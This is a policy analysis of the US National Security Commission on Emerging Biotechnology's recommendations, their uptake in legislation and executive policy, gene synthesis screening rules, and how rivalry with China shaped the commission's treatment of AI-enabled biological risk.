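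Section 1654 addresses a gap in the commission's 49 recommendations, which omitted tests of general-purpose models. The commission publicized the section, but its final report does not call for it, so the idea probably came from elsewhere. Under the section, an AI company that wanted Pentagon contracts would have to show that its model met the standard, and might then apply the same safeguards to the version it sells to the public. But a company that did not want Pentagon business could ignore the framework, as could anyone who had already downloaded a capable model.

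NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments that members submitted to the House bill and matches each with the commission's advice. Most would promote biotechnology, for example through test factories, high school classes or a center for drug manufacturing. Two amendments from Khanna would treat biotechnology facilities and genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, and one from another member would increase diplomacy on biosecurity. None of the 13 would create the single biosafety and biosecurity body.

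One amendment would remove an objection to putting that body in the Commerce Department. It would place the Independence Investment Fund in the Treasury, so Commerce would not have a financial stake in companies it regulated.

### The data bills and the laboratories

Young and Senator Alex Padilla, another commissioner, helped introduce the Web of Biological Data Act on June 11, 2026. It would create the single point of entry to federal biological data that the commission had proposed. Separate bills would have NIST set standards for AI-ready data and have the Interior Department sequence organisms on public land. The SCALE Biology Act would add a NIST research program on measuring biological systems consistently. All these bills closely follow the commission's recommendations.

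Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Google's parent, endorsed the four data and measurement bills and a fifth on gene synthesis screening. Both are leading developers of biological AI, and they have an interest in the program because the government would pay for data they could use to train models. The screening bill would bring them no such benefit, so their support for it is better evidence of concern about misuse.

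So far, the executive branch has done more than Congress to build the data system. In 2026, the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a network of cloud laboratories that AI can program, while the commission had asked for $80 million over five years. The foundation presented the network as part of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI. The commission had recommended the laboratories first, but the administration had its own reasons to build them, and its network extends beyond the commission's plan for biology.

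The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also called for automated cloud laboratories. It told agencies to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land so that developers could train biological models on the results. This idea is so specific that the White House probably took it from the commission. It is the best example of an AI proposal moving from the final report into executive policy, although the plan only asked agencies to explore the program, not to fund it.

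### What the White House did about dangerous research

The biosecurity section of the AI Action Plan drew less on the commission's work. The White House wanted institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, with enforcement rather than voluntary promises. It also wanted those companies to share information about suspicious customers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with security agencies to test AI models for national security risks. The commission's final report supports the purchasing requirement but has no equivalent of the proposal for testing AI models.

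Two months before the plan, on May 5, 2025, President Trump had issued the executive order "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in China and certain other countries. Such research could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread more easily. Within the United States, the order suspended federally funded research of this type at least until a new policy was ready. It also required officials to revise or replace the Biden administration's 2024 policies on high-risk research and gene synthesis.

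The President chose a pause less than a month after the commission criticized moratoria. The administration then took more than a year to prepare the replacement policy, leaving researchers without settled rules in the meantime. The delay supports the commission's case for preparing in advance, though it does not show that the pause was wrong, since some of the work could have been very dangerous.

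The new policy appeared in July 2026 as the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains how it applies to AI. The policy covers work in which a scientist uses a computer to design a change to a virus and then plans to make that virus, if the virus meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building a model that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern.

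Drawing the line here makes sense if the main danger begins when someone makes an organism. It also lets researchers build models for vaccine design without special permission. But a federally funded team could follow the policy by never making anything dangerous, then publish a model that someone else uses to do so. Controls on the most sensitive training data or on access to the model would address this case, but the policy leaves both to others.

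### Gene synthesis screening

The government has done more on gene synthesis screening than on any other part of biosecurity. The White House's April 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was meant to require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that followed good screening practices. After the May 2025 order, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) posted a notice on its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page that agencies would revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

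NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the new system works. Recipients of federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. NIST tests the screening software and maintains the list of dangerous sequences. If the software flags an order, the result goes directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers keep records for at least eight years.

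The rules for benchtop machines are an advance. New machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor what their scientists buy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

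The policy's main limitation is that it depends on federal money, so a private company, or an individual with no grant, can still use a supplier that does not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting in *Science*, gives several experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that some important wording was vague and that the minimum length for screening left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but does not require it.

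Endy also worried about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend the stopgap until March 19, 2027. Stopgaps generally keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level, so NIST may have to start this work with money it already has.

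The commission contributed relatively little to this outcome. It wanted common, enforceable screening standards, but companies had screened voluntarily for years, and the federal framework came out a year before its final report. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support for legal requirements, and incidents that drew attention to biosecurity. She also warns of regulatory capture, where the regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. She suggests that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty.

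Extending the rules to every customer would require an act of Congress. NTI wants members to combine S. 3741, the bill that would have the Commerce Department write screening rules, with the House's H.R. 10197. It also wants NIST to test software against AI-designed sequences. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce all the pending bills then, because they lapse when the current Congress ends.

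### Bills and hearings on AI models

Congress has many ideas about AI and biological risk. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devoted a 15-page appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI in August 2026. But when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the subject in November, Congress had not given any federal agency broad authority over AI in biology. The new screening policy does not provide that authority, because it places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but not necessarily on the developers of AI models and design tools.

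Congressional Research Service analysts picked out several Senate bills, including S. 3952 and S. 4363. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against AI's unintended use to develop chemical, biological or radiological threats. S. 4363 would add engineered biology to the next federal assessment of biological threats and have officials consider how to modernize the relevant laws and programs. That assessment resembles the annual intelligence reports that the commission's staff suggested in 2024, although a single assessment would go out of date quickly.

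The investigations subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology held a hearing on the subject, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race*, on September 16, 2026. The three listed witnesses, none of them a commissioner, were Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gronvall. As the subtitle shows, the committee framed safety as part of a global competition, as the commission had. The hearing brought the issue before a committee responsible for civilian science, whose attention the commission's proposals needed, but it was an oversight hearing and did not advance a bill.

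### A plan written before the research cuts

The commission finished its research in February 2025, as the new administration was beginning to cut federal science. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes a later Senate hearing at which Senator Patty Murray said the National Institutes of Health had laid off thousands of scientists and grant administrators and cancelled 5,000 grants. One witness, Ramachandran, said the biotechnology industry did not have the money to make up the shortfall.

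In May 2025, the White House proposed cutting the NIH budget by about $18 billion in a single year. The commission's whole program would add an average of $3 billion a year in spending, about one-sixth of that cut. Congress refused and kept the NIH budget roughly level, but that does not bring back the staff who left or complete experiments that stopped partway.

The cuts weakened the plan in ways that new money for equipment would not fix. The commission expected federally funded laboratories to produce much of the data for AI models, and laboratories that lose their grants can't produce it. The plan also relied on experienced officials to write standards, decide who could see sensitive datasets and supervise grants. The protective proposals needed these officials at least as much as the data program did.

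The commission said little about the President's budget in its public review of 2025. Young and Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, named regulation, scaling up production and the workforce as the main difficulties for American companies and urged Congress to act faster. One of the commission's discussion papers that year dealt with the future of science. But as a bipartisan commission led by a Republican senator, it had an obvious reason not to make the budget its main subject.

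### The commission's later papers and campaign

Since April 2025, the commission has published at least six further analyses. Its three discussion papers of 2025 covered the future of science, competition with China and the regulation of biotechnology. In 2026 it added papers on rare diseases, on China's use of what the commission's July newsletter called "our biotech playbook", and on brain-computer interfaces. None of the six is mainly about AI or misuse, whereas the staff published four papers on AI and biology in January 2024 alone.

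The commission put more effort into persuading others to adopt its existing recommendations. By its own figures, NSCEB held 312 meetings on Capitol Hill and took its tour to 18 states in 2025. In 2026 it began publishing draft bills that any member of Congress could introduce. This was a reasonable use of a temporary staff, since a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. It also meant that the commission did not revisit its judgement of AI risk in a major paper while AI models were improving very quickly.

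Other organizations have continued the work on protection. In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists endorsed much of the commission's diagnosis and called the American biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats. On competition, the House Select Committee on the CCP released its own biotechnology report in November 2026, and its *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026) advertised support from companies. After the commission closes at the end of December, its proposals on competition will therefore have an official sponsor in the House, at least while that committee exists, but its proposal for a biosafety and biosecurity body has no comparable sponsor.

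### Whether promotion or protection went further

Proposals to promote biotechnology advanced further in Congress than proposals to protect against accidents and misuse. The law now provides for a biotechnology office in the Pentagon, and prizes and pilot programs may soon follow, but Congress has not created the agency that was the central proposal for protection. The limits on suppliers are also law, but they guard against a rival country and have little effect on the danger of an engineered outbreak.

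The executive branch balanced promotion and safety more evenly than Congress did. It announced far more money for cloud laboratories than the commission had requested, but it also backed gene synthesis screening with penalties that laboratories will take seriously. The screening policy is probably the program's most important measure for preventing a catastrophe, and it would very likely exist even if the commission had never met. The commission's influence is clearest in the promotion of biotechnology, above all at the Pentagon.

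## How competition with China shaped the report's account of catastrophe

Congress did not mention China when it created the commission, but the commission wrote its final report as a plan for outpacing China. In the executive summary, it called for a "two-track strategy: make America innovate faster, and slow China down". The first track consists of research money, biological data, factories, training and simpler regulation. The second would limit Chinese suppliers, American investment in Chinese biotechnology, exports of advanced equipment and access to American data.

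The commission said the United States had three years to act. It expected a breakthrough in biotechnology as sudden as the release of ChatGPT, and warned that if China made it first, Americans would never catch up. It had good evidence that China was gaining. In 2010, researchers in the United States wrote 45% of the world's most cited papers on synthetic biology, and Chinese researchers wrote 13%. By 2023, the Chinese share was 60% and the American share was 7%. Over the decade to 2023, the share of clinical trials started by Chinese drug companies rose from 3% to 28%.

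The commission had less support for its claim that second place would be permanent. Its own favorite comparison, military aviation, suggests that a country can catch up. By the commission's account, the United States fell behind in airpower before the First World War but recovered in time to benefit enormously in the Second. The three-year deadline matters for safety because officials who think they must meet it to avoid permanent defeat will find it hard to defend any rule that takes time to write or follow.

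### Four imagined catastrophes

In the executive summary, the commission writes that the future of biotechnology "Has Immense Potential" if the United States acts and "Could Be Catastrophic" if it fails to act. It illustrates each future with four short scenarios. The good ones are titled Defend, Build, Nourish and Heal, and the bad ones that mirror them are titled Attack, Destroy, Starve and Harm. The commission did not match the bad scenarios to particular recommendations, so the last column of the table gives the closest of its 49 recommendations for each.

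| Scenario | Who causes the harm | Part played by AI | Closest remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: enhanced soldiers overwhelm American forces | A foreign military | None in the scenario, though the commission elsewhere imagines soldiers' minds fused with AI | Faster military use of biotechnology; limits on investment and exports that help China's military |
| Destroy: engineered microbes weaken roads, buildings and bridges | Unnamed enemies | Helps adversaries make weapons that are hard to detect | Intelligence on rivals' biotechnology; wargames |
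| Starve: a modified disease ruins American farming | Unnamed adversaries | None | Updated controls on dangerous pathogens |
| Harm: a rival cuts off medicines during a war | A foreign supplier, with China as the example | None | More drug manufacturing at home; disclosure of weak points in supply chains |

Attack is the most remote of the four. It relies partly on brain-computer interfaces, which the commission considered far off. The commission also imagined China editing embryos for intelligence, but a child born that way would not reach military age for almost two decades. A three-year deadline would make little difference to either technology.

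In the scenario titled "Destroy", the commission compared the damage to the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which cost an estimated $15 million for each day it was closed. The comparison gives an idea of the cost but is not evidence that a microbe could bring down a bridge. "Destroy" is the only one of the four scenarios that mentions AI, as an example of a technology that could "supercharge" biotechnology in an enemy's hands.

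The Starve scenario comes closest to catastrophic biological risk, because a new disease in a staple crop could cause hunger far beyond the United States. But the commission described the scenario inconsistently. Someone modifies a plant pathogen to attack American crops, yet the result is the death of livestock, which plant diseases rarely infect.

Dependence on China for medicines could cause harm without any advanced biotechnology. The commission wrote that the United States imports up to 90% of some common medicines, such as ibuprofen, from China. *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputes that the dependence is overwhelming. China supplied less than 6% of American imports of finished medicines in 2024 and 8% of the active ingredients in prescription drugs. India and Ireland both exported more.

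Both sets of figures can be right, because a country can depend heavily on China for a few cheap pills while buying most of its medicines elsewhere. China also sells chemicals to manufacturers in other countries, so some of the dependence is indirect. Companies make most of the drugs in question by ordinary chemistry, as ChinaTalk points out, so leading the world in gene editing would not by itself secure the supply. A long shortage could kill many people, but it would be more a problem of trade and manufacturing than of dangerous biology.

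None of the four scenarios is an engineered pandemic, the standard example of a biological catastrophe. The mirrored layout may partly explain this, since each disaster had to reverse one of the promised benefits. Catastrophe in these pages mostly means what would happen to the United States if it lost the race. The harm is always deliberate and comes from an adversary, which rules out a leak from an American laboratory or an American using an American AI model to design a virus.

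### Engineered pathogens and people without a state

The commission discussed engineered pathogens in its introduction, under a heading about what adversaries would do if they won. It wrote that "bad actors, whether state or nonstate", could use biotechnology to disrupt societies and destroy economies, and might obtain biological weapons far more powerful than those of the past. It then asked readers to imagine an adversary making lethal new pathogens or toxins whose origins were impossible to trace.

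This passage describes the danger that most worries biosecurity specialists, but the commission proposed the same remedy as before, that the United States maintain "superior and overwhelming capabilities" while keeping its own ban on biological weapons. The commission had already argued that mastering biotechnology was the best deterrent because it would let the country prevent, detect and respond to any biological event.

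That remedy works for defense but less well as a threat of punishment. A country that can design and produce a vaccine within weeks will save lives no matter who started the outbreak, and an attacker who expects this has less reason to try. But a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify, and a small group may have no territory or economy to threaten.

The Harvard study *Deterrence by Resilience* treats untraceable attacks as a separate problem. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommended that the government turn FELIX, a research program for detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. The service would have a reference library of the traces that particular laboratories and methods leave behind, and AI tools for identifying AI-designed agents. None of the commission's 49 recommendations is mainly about attribution, although the funding they include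 for intelligence agencies might pay for some of this work.

The commission also presented easier and cheaper biological engineering as a benefit, though the same change makes nonstate actors more dangerous. It predicted that people would soon engineer biology as easily as they now use computers, and it welcomed falling prices because more people could solve more problems. In a Hoover Institution report covered by The Washington Times (2025), Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that once biological manufacturing is widely dispersed, anyone might be able to obtain whatever pathogen or toxin they wanted.

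If both predictions are right, the tools that let a small company develop a new enzyme will also be available to someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Rules on access and screening might stop that person, and they would be just as necessary if China had no biotechnology industry. Winning the race with China would not, because the person might live in the United States and use the best American tools.

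### Working with China "where prudent"

The commission did leave room for cooperation. The last of its four principles for action was to work with other countries, "including China where prudent", on best practices and standards for biosafety and biosecurity, because better standards could help prevent or reduce future biological threats "regardless of their origin". This is the executive summary's clearest statement that an outbreak would matter whether or not a rival had caused it.

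The principle does not define when cooperation is prudent. The commission gave a reason for caution by accusing China of withholding information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic and of failing to honor other international commitments. The most relevant recommendation, 6.2a, would have the State Department and NIST support international norms, at a cost of $50 million over five years. It falls under the pillar on allies and partners and refers to shared values as well as shared interests. A diplomat could use the principle to open talks with Beijing, but the commission did not propose an agenda for them.

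In its 2023 interim report, the commission paid more attention than in its final report to how countries might misread each other's actions. It wrote that preventing such misinterpretation was "essential for the safe development of biotechnologies". It acknowledged that foreign governments could misread American defensive or civilian work, and said it might consider ways to reduce that risk. None of the 49 final recommendations has reducing that risk as its stated purpose.

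The omission matters because defensive research can look offensive. A military laboratory may study how a virus escapes a vaccine in order to make a better vaccine, and an outsider who sees only the experiment may suspect a weapons program. If each side starts more research to keep up, both will handle more dangerous material and an accident becomes more likely. Strong language about winning makes innocent explanations harder to believe, although it does not cause this cycle by itself.

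### From one of three pillars to one of 49 recommendations

The most visible change between the commission's two reports is how prominently they treat misuse. Protection against misuse was one of three pillars in the interim report, but in the final report it became recommendation 4.4a, the last item under the fourth of six pillars, "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors".

The change is smaller than it looks from the numbers. The interim report set out a research plan, so its pillars were headings for questions the commission had not yet answered. Recommendation 4.4a is unusually broad, covering accidents, misuse, research, licensing and enforcement. The commission also gave it the stronger wording that Congress "must" act. Several other recommendations relate to responsible use, including ethical principles for military biotechnology, biosecurity training for federal employees and the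 work on international norms.

Misuse took up a smaller share of the final report than of the interim report's plan. The plan's pillar on misuse filled three of its 19 pages, or about 16%. In the final report, the section on harms fills four of the roughly 105 pages in the six chapters of recommendations, or about 4%. Those four pages are more specific than the earlier three, since they propose an agency and list its powers. The share fell because the commission added far more material on manufacturing, investment, defense and trade.

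The commission was already describing a race with China in its 2023 interim report, which has a chapter called "China's sprint to close the gap" and says the United States "must win" the contest over how the world uses biotechnology. But the commission then saw the United States as still the global leader, and it gave the danger of misuse as one reason to stay ahead in both technology and safeguards. By 2025 it believed the country was falling behind in key areas. It had also replaced a heading about protecting people from misuse with one about competitors, though much of the advice under the new heading was still about protection.

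### What the budget can show

The commission requested $1.04 billion over five years for the safety body in recommendation 4.4a, or 6.9% of the $15.142 billion total. It requested nearly five times as much, $5 billion (33%), for the research program to make biology predictably engineerable.

The safety body nevertheless has the fourth-largest request of the 49. Only three would receive more: the $5 billion program, a set of biotechnology centers at the national laboratories ($1.2 billion), and the Independence Investment Fund ($1.065 billion). Sixteen recommendations have no funding. Without the $5 billion program, the safety body's share of the requested funding would be about 10%.

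The 6.9% share is only a rough measure of concern about catastrophe. It counts too much because the body would deal with all of biosafety and biosecurity, and much of its money might go to inspections, staff training and preventing small accidents. The funding table does not separate these from work on pandemics or AI. The share also omits other recommendations that would aid defense. Adding the $50 million for international norms and the $200 million for intelligence on rivals' biotechnology raises it to 8.5%. Some of the money for research on large-scale production could also speed up vaccine manufacturing.

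Spending is also a poor guide to priorities because some important measures cost little. The trade and investment restrictions meant to slow China were half of the commission's strategy but only about 0.6% of the total proposed spending. The commission requested $75 million to improve the screening of foreign investment and $10 million to investigate unfair Chinese pricing. It put the cost of the supplier ban, the limits on American investment in China, the export controls and the data oversight at zero.

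A law requiring AI developers to test their models for biological risks would place most of the cost on companies. The commission could have proposed one without changing its budget much, so the absence of such a proposal is better evidence of its priorities than any percentage of the budget.

### The case that competition sharpened concern

Many members of Congress care more about China than about laboratory safety, and the commission used competition with China to give them a reason to care about safety too. In the section on harms, it argued that China was advancing too quickly for the United States to keep improving its safety rules only sporadically. It also argued that better rules would give American companies and universities the confidence to innovate, which would make good regulation a competitive advantage.

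Commissioners argued publicly that the United States was in a race with China. Dov Zakheim made the case two days after the final report came out, in an op-ed reproduced as QOSHE's *America can't afford to fall behind China* (2025). He expected biotechnology combined with AI to transform defense, supply chains, farming, health and computing within a decade. In CBN News' *Alarm Sounded*, Todd Young, the chair, said Chinese researchers were focused on problems whose solution would "help their war fighters". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agreed with the commission's assessment in FDD's *U.S. at Risk of Falling Behind China in Biotechnology* (2025), which describes the two countries as nearly equal in a range of fields.

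Supporters can point out that the report takes a strong position on safety for a commission whose mandate mentioned only the military risks of biotechnology. The commission's Republicans and Democrats unanimously backed a new regulator, requested more than $1 billion for it, and wanted it to have enforceable powers over gene synthesis and high-containment laboratories.

It is less clear that competition with China produced these results. The bipartisan commission gave protection more prominence in 2023, when its language about China was milder, and industry also had its own reasons for wanting common rules on gene synthesis. Congress has enacted limits on Chinese suppliers but has not provided the $1.04 billion or created the safety body, which suggests that the competition has done little to make protection more urgent to the committees that would have to act.

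The enforceable powers are the best part of the commission's argument, because a report on competitiveness could easily have asked companies only to follow voluntary guidelines. The commission also rejected the idea that safety and success are opposites, and wrote that sacrificing American values for short-term gains would endanger the country's lead. Taken as a whole, the report does not justify abandoning safety rules.

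### The case that it softened concern

The opposing argument is that competition with China led the commission to look for danger abroad, treat faster development as the solution, and neglect accidents and the misuse of American tools. Some of these charges are better founded than others.

The four scenarios support the charge that the report presents rivals as the danger, and some press coverage reinforced that emphasis. Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* (2025) introduced the final report with body armor, camouflage, super soldiers and bacteria that detect land mines. A reader could conclude that biotechnology was mainly a new kind of weapons race.

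The commission had good reason to worry about states. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons program during the Cold War, and no terrorist group has come close to matching it. But governments also have reason to hold back, since a virus released against another country can spread back to the attacker. In a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute noted that states find large-scale biological weapons of limited military use because they are hard to control.

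Nonstate groups may be less cautious than governments, and Chaudhry attributed most of their past failures to the difficulty of obtaining, growing and weaponizing pathogens. AI could reduce some of that difficulty. A threat assessment should therefore cover both capable governments and less capable groups that may be harder to deter. The commission mentioned both but discussed only governments in detail.

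Faster research can produce vaccines, tests and treatments sooner, so speed is partly a defense, but it also leaves less time to check whether an experiment or a model is safe. A 2024 paper from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, warned that the haste, great ambition and dual-use potential of Chinese biotechnology together created a serious risk of unintended disaster, from an accident that starts a pandemic to a genetic arms race.

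Any danger from rushed research in Chinese laboratories also applies to American ones. American laboratories may have better oversight, but the commission's section on harms describes that oversight as fragmented and out of date. The United States can safely move faster only if it repairs the oversight first or at the same time. The commission recommended both moving faster and repairing oversight, but it did not require the safety body to be working before the new research money arrived.

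Defenders of the race reply that only the leading country can shape global norms, so slowing down would give that power to China. Leading probably does give a country more influence, because foreign companies want access to its market and scientists, but it does not guarantee good rules. The commission wrote that the United States had spent 20 years "trying and failing to protect against harms without stifling innovation", and by the commission's own account the country led the world in biotechnology for most of that time.

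The report's four scenarios leave out accidents, but recommendation 4.4a covers them, so the criticism that the report overlooks accidents is only half right. The criticism that it overlooks the risks of American tools is stronger, because the commission never proposed testing general-purpose AI models for biological risks.

Factors other than competition may also explain that gap. The commission's mandate included little about risk, another group already worked on biodefense, and a federal AI institute already existed. Timing may have contributed too, because the commission did much of its research while the combination of AI and biology was still a specialty. After a workshop, CGSR, a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported that the subject had gone from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years (CGSR, 2026). But the commission's staff had suggested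 risk assessments of AI models in January 2024, so the commissioners knew of the option.

Other supporters of the race have proposed much stricter controls on AI. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, calls American dominance "essential" because of competition with China. It also criticizes voluntary safeguards on AI models as vulnerable to competitive pressure, and proposes that government-licensed auditors enforce them on the most advanced models. It would also require screening of all synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones, and licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment.

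The commission could have believed that the United States was racing China and still proposed rules for AI models. But that belief made it easier to leave them out, because a plan to outpace China can seem complete without any rule for American AI companies. The framing probably also made the commission more concerned about hostile governments and less attentive to people in the United States.

### Critics who dispute the race itself

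Some critics have questioned the report's picture of China more than that picture's effect on safety. ChinaTalk calls China the "organizing principle" of the final report because Chinese activity shaped the recommendations, supplied the measures of success and created the urgency. It objects that people often discuss China as if it were a single, perfectly coordinated actor. In practice, ministries and local governments run overlapping funds, experienced managers are scarce, and private investment has cooled since the pandemic.

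ChinaTalk calls the $15 billion a necessary first step and praises several of the commission's proposals for helping companies, but warns that a poor understanding of China would direct money to the wrong problems. In the medicines scenario, for example, a government that mistook a shortage of cheap chemicals for a failure of biotechnology might build the wrong factories.

A government that studied China's biotechnology only to measure who was ahead might also overlook the risk of catastrophe, because it could learn how many papers Chinese scientists publish without learning how safely they work. The commission's recommendation on intelligence is broad enough to cover both subjects, but American agencies would have to choose to collect information on safety.

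In *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State*, published in the conservative magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2025) doubted the commission's stated purpose and described its staff as national security insiders. The worry that governments will use a security threat to gain power is reasonable, and the proposed body would have considerable power over laboratories. But "biosecurity state" is a poor description of a program that would spend most of its money on research and industry and would exempt familiar products from unnecessary regulation.

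The commission has not softened its language in response. In June 2026 it published a scorecard, *U.S. vs. China* (2026), comparing American and Chinese action on its main recommendations. The commission concludes that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook" and that time to act is running out. Such a comparison is an effective way to embarrass slow-moving officials but a poor way to judge safety, because a country can be ahead of its rival and still be badly protected.

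### How three groups of experts described the danger

Specialists who start from biological risk describe the same technology in three documents published since the final report. They differ from the commission most clearly on where they expect the danger to come from.

The first is NTI's international *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from 2025. More than 40 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and an employee of Anthropic. Several signatories work in China, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety research center. The statement refers to "malicious actors" and accidents but names no rival state.

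Its signatories wrote that AI could help a malicious person find knowledge and solve practical problems. It could also help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature, which they thought might be possible within a few years. They added that AI could weaken defenses, for example by helping a pathogen evade detection, medicines or DNA screening. Their worst case was an engineered outbreak as damaging as COVID-19 or much worse, which none of the commission's four scenarios includes.

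The statement had to avoid the hardest questions so that scientists from rival countries could all sign it. It calls for governance and technical guardrails but does not specify who should enforce them or what to do about a government that cheats. The commission was more practical about enforcement. Still, the signatures are evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on the nature of the danger, a necessary first step toward the common standards the commission wanted.

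The second document came from a meeting that commission officials attended. The Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 experts together in Washington on June 12, 2025, two months after the commission's final report. It held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, and published the findings in January 2026.

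Participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, but not on how quickly. Many routes to catastrophe remained speculative, and laboratory work still depended on skills learned by practice. Their main complaint was that testing had fallen behind. One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' own account is an example of the problem, since it cites the commission's White Paper 3 on biological design tools, which was then two years old.

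The participants favored several layers of defense, so that the failure of one would not defeat the whole defense. Developers would control access to risky abilities, DNA suppliers would check orders, and health agencies would detect and respond to outbreaks. The participants also knew that such layers can fail. BioWatch, a federal system for detecting biological attacks in cities, had raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes, and officials trusted it less than they once had.

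The federation turned the discussion into a list of options, including risk-based access to AI models' biological abilities and a government program to test the models rapidly. It said that participants had not necessarily endorsed these options, so the officials' attendance does not show what the commission thought of them. But the commission did hear the case for testing models soon after it had left such tests out of its recommendations. On China, participants thought that scientific meetings and unofficial talks between experts could improve safety even while governments were at odds.

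The third document, *Deterrence by Resilience*, is closest to the commission's report in scale and purpose. Its lead author, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. Her team wanted the United States to lead in biotechnology, proposed an industrial policy modeled on the CHIPS Act for semiconductors, and worried about dependence on Chinese medicines. They also rejected the idea that innovation and security must compete, because the same data, computers and factories can serve both.

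Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall's team began by observing that abilities once confined to government programs were spreading to new actors. The subtitle of an Executive Functions interview with her, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, refers to designing biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account". Her team concluded that threats of punishment and attempts to block access were no longer enough. "Deterrence by resilience" means discouraging attacks by being able to detect them early, trace them, treat the sick and recover quickly, so that an attacker expects to achieve little.

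From this starting point, the Harvard team made recommendations that the commission had not. The most advanced AI models and automated laboratories would face federal rules once they passed set thresholds of computing power and biological ability. Developers would have to test high-risk models before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that went further, for example by hiring independent auditors, could receive tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. The team accepted that compliance would have costs, and wanted the government to keep checking the effect on innovation.

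The Harvard team had an advantage over the commission because it wrote 16 months later, after AI models had become much more capable. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense moved toward a similar position in July 2026, concluding that large language models could now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. It also described a race, but its paper is subtitled "Winning the Race Against Biological Threats", so the opponent is the disease or weapon rather than another country.

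The Harvard study is also more definite than the commission about talking to Beijing. It calls for a structured dialogue with China on reducing the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to past dialogues on preventing nuclear terrorism. The United States would continue to compete in manufacturing and medicine. Both governments have reason to fear that a small group could build a weapon neither of them could control.

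Sherwood-Randall and colleagues took as their model former defense secretary Ash Carter's work in the early 1990s, when the United States helped former Soviet republics secure their nuclear weapons. Those republics badly needed American money and expertise. China needs neither, so a dialogue with it would have to rest on shared fear alone. The talks could begin with modest steps such as common standards for screening DNA orders, which would not require either country to reveal its most valuable research.
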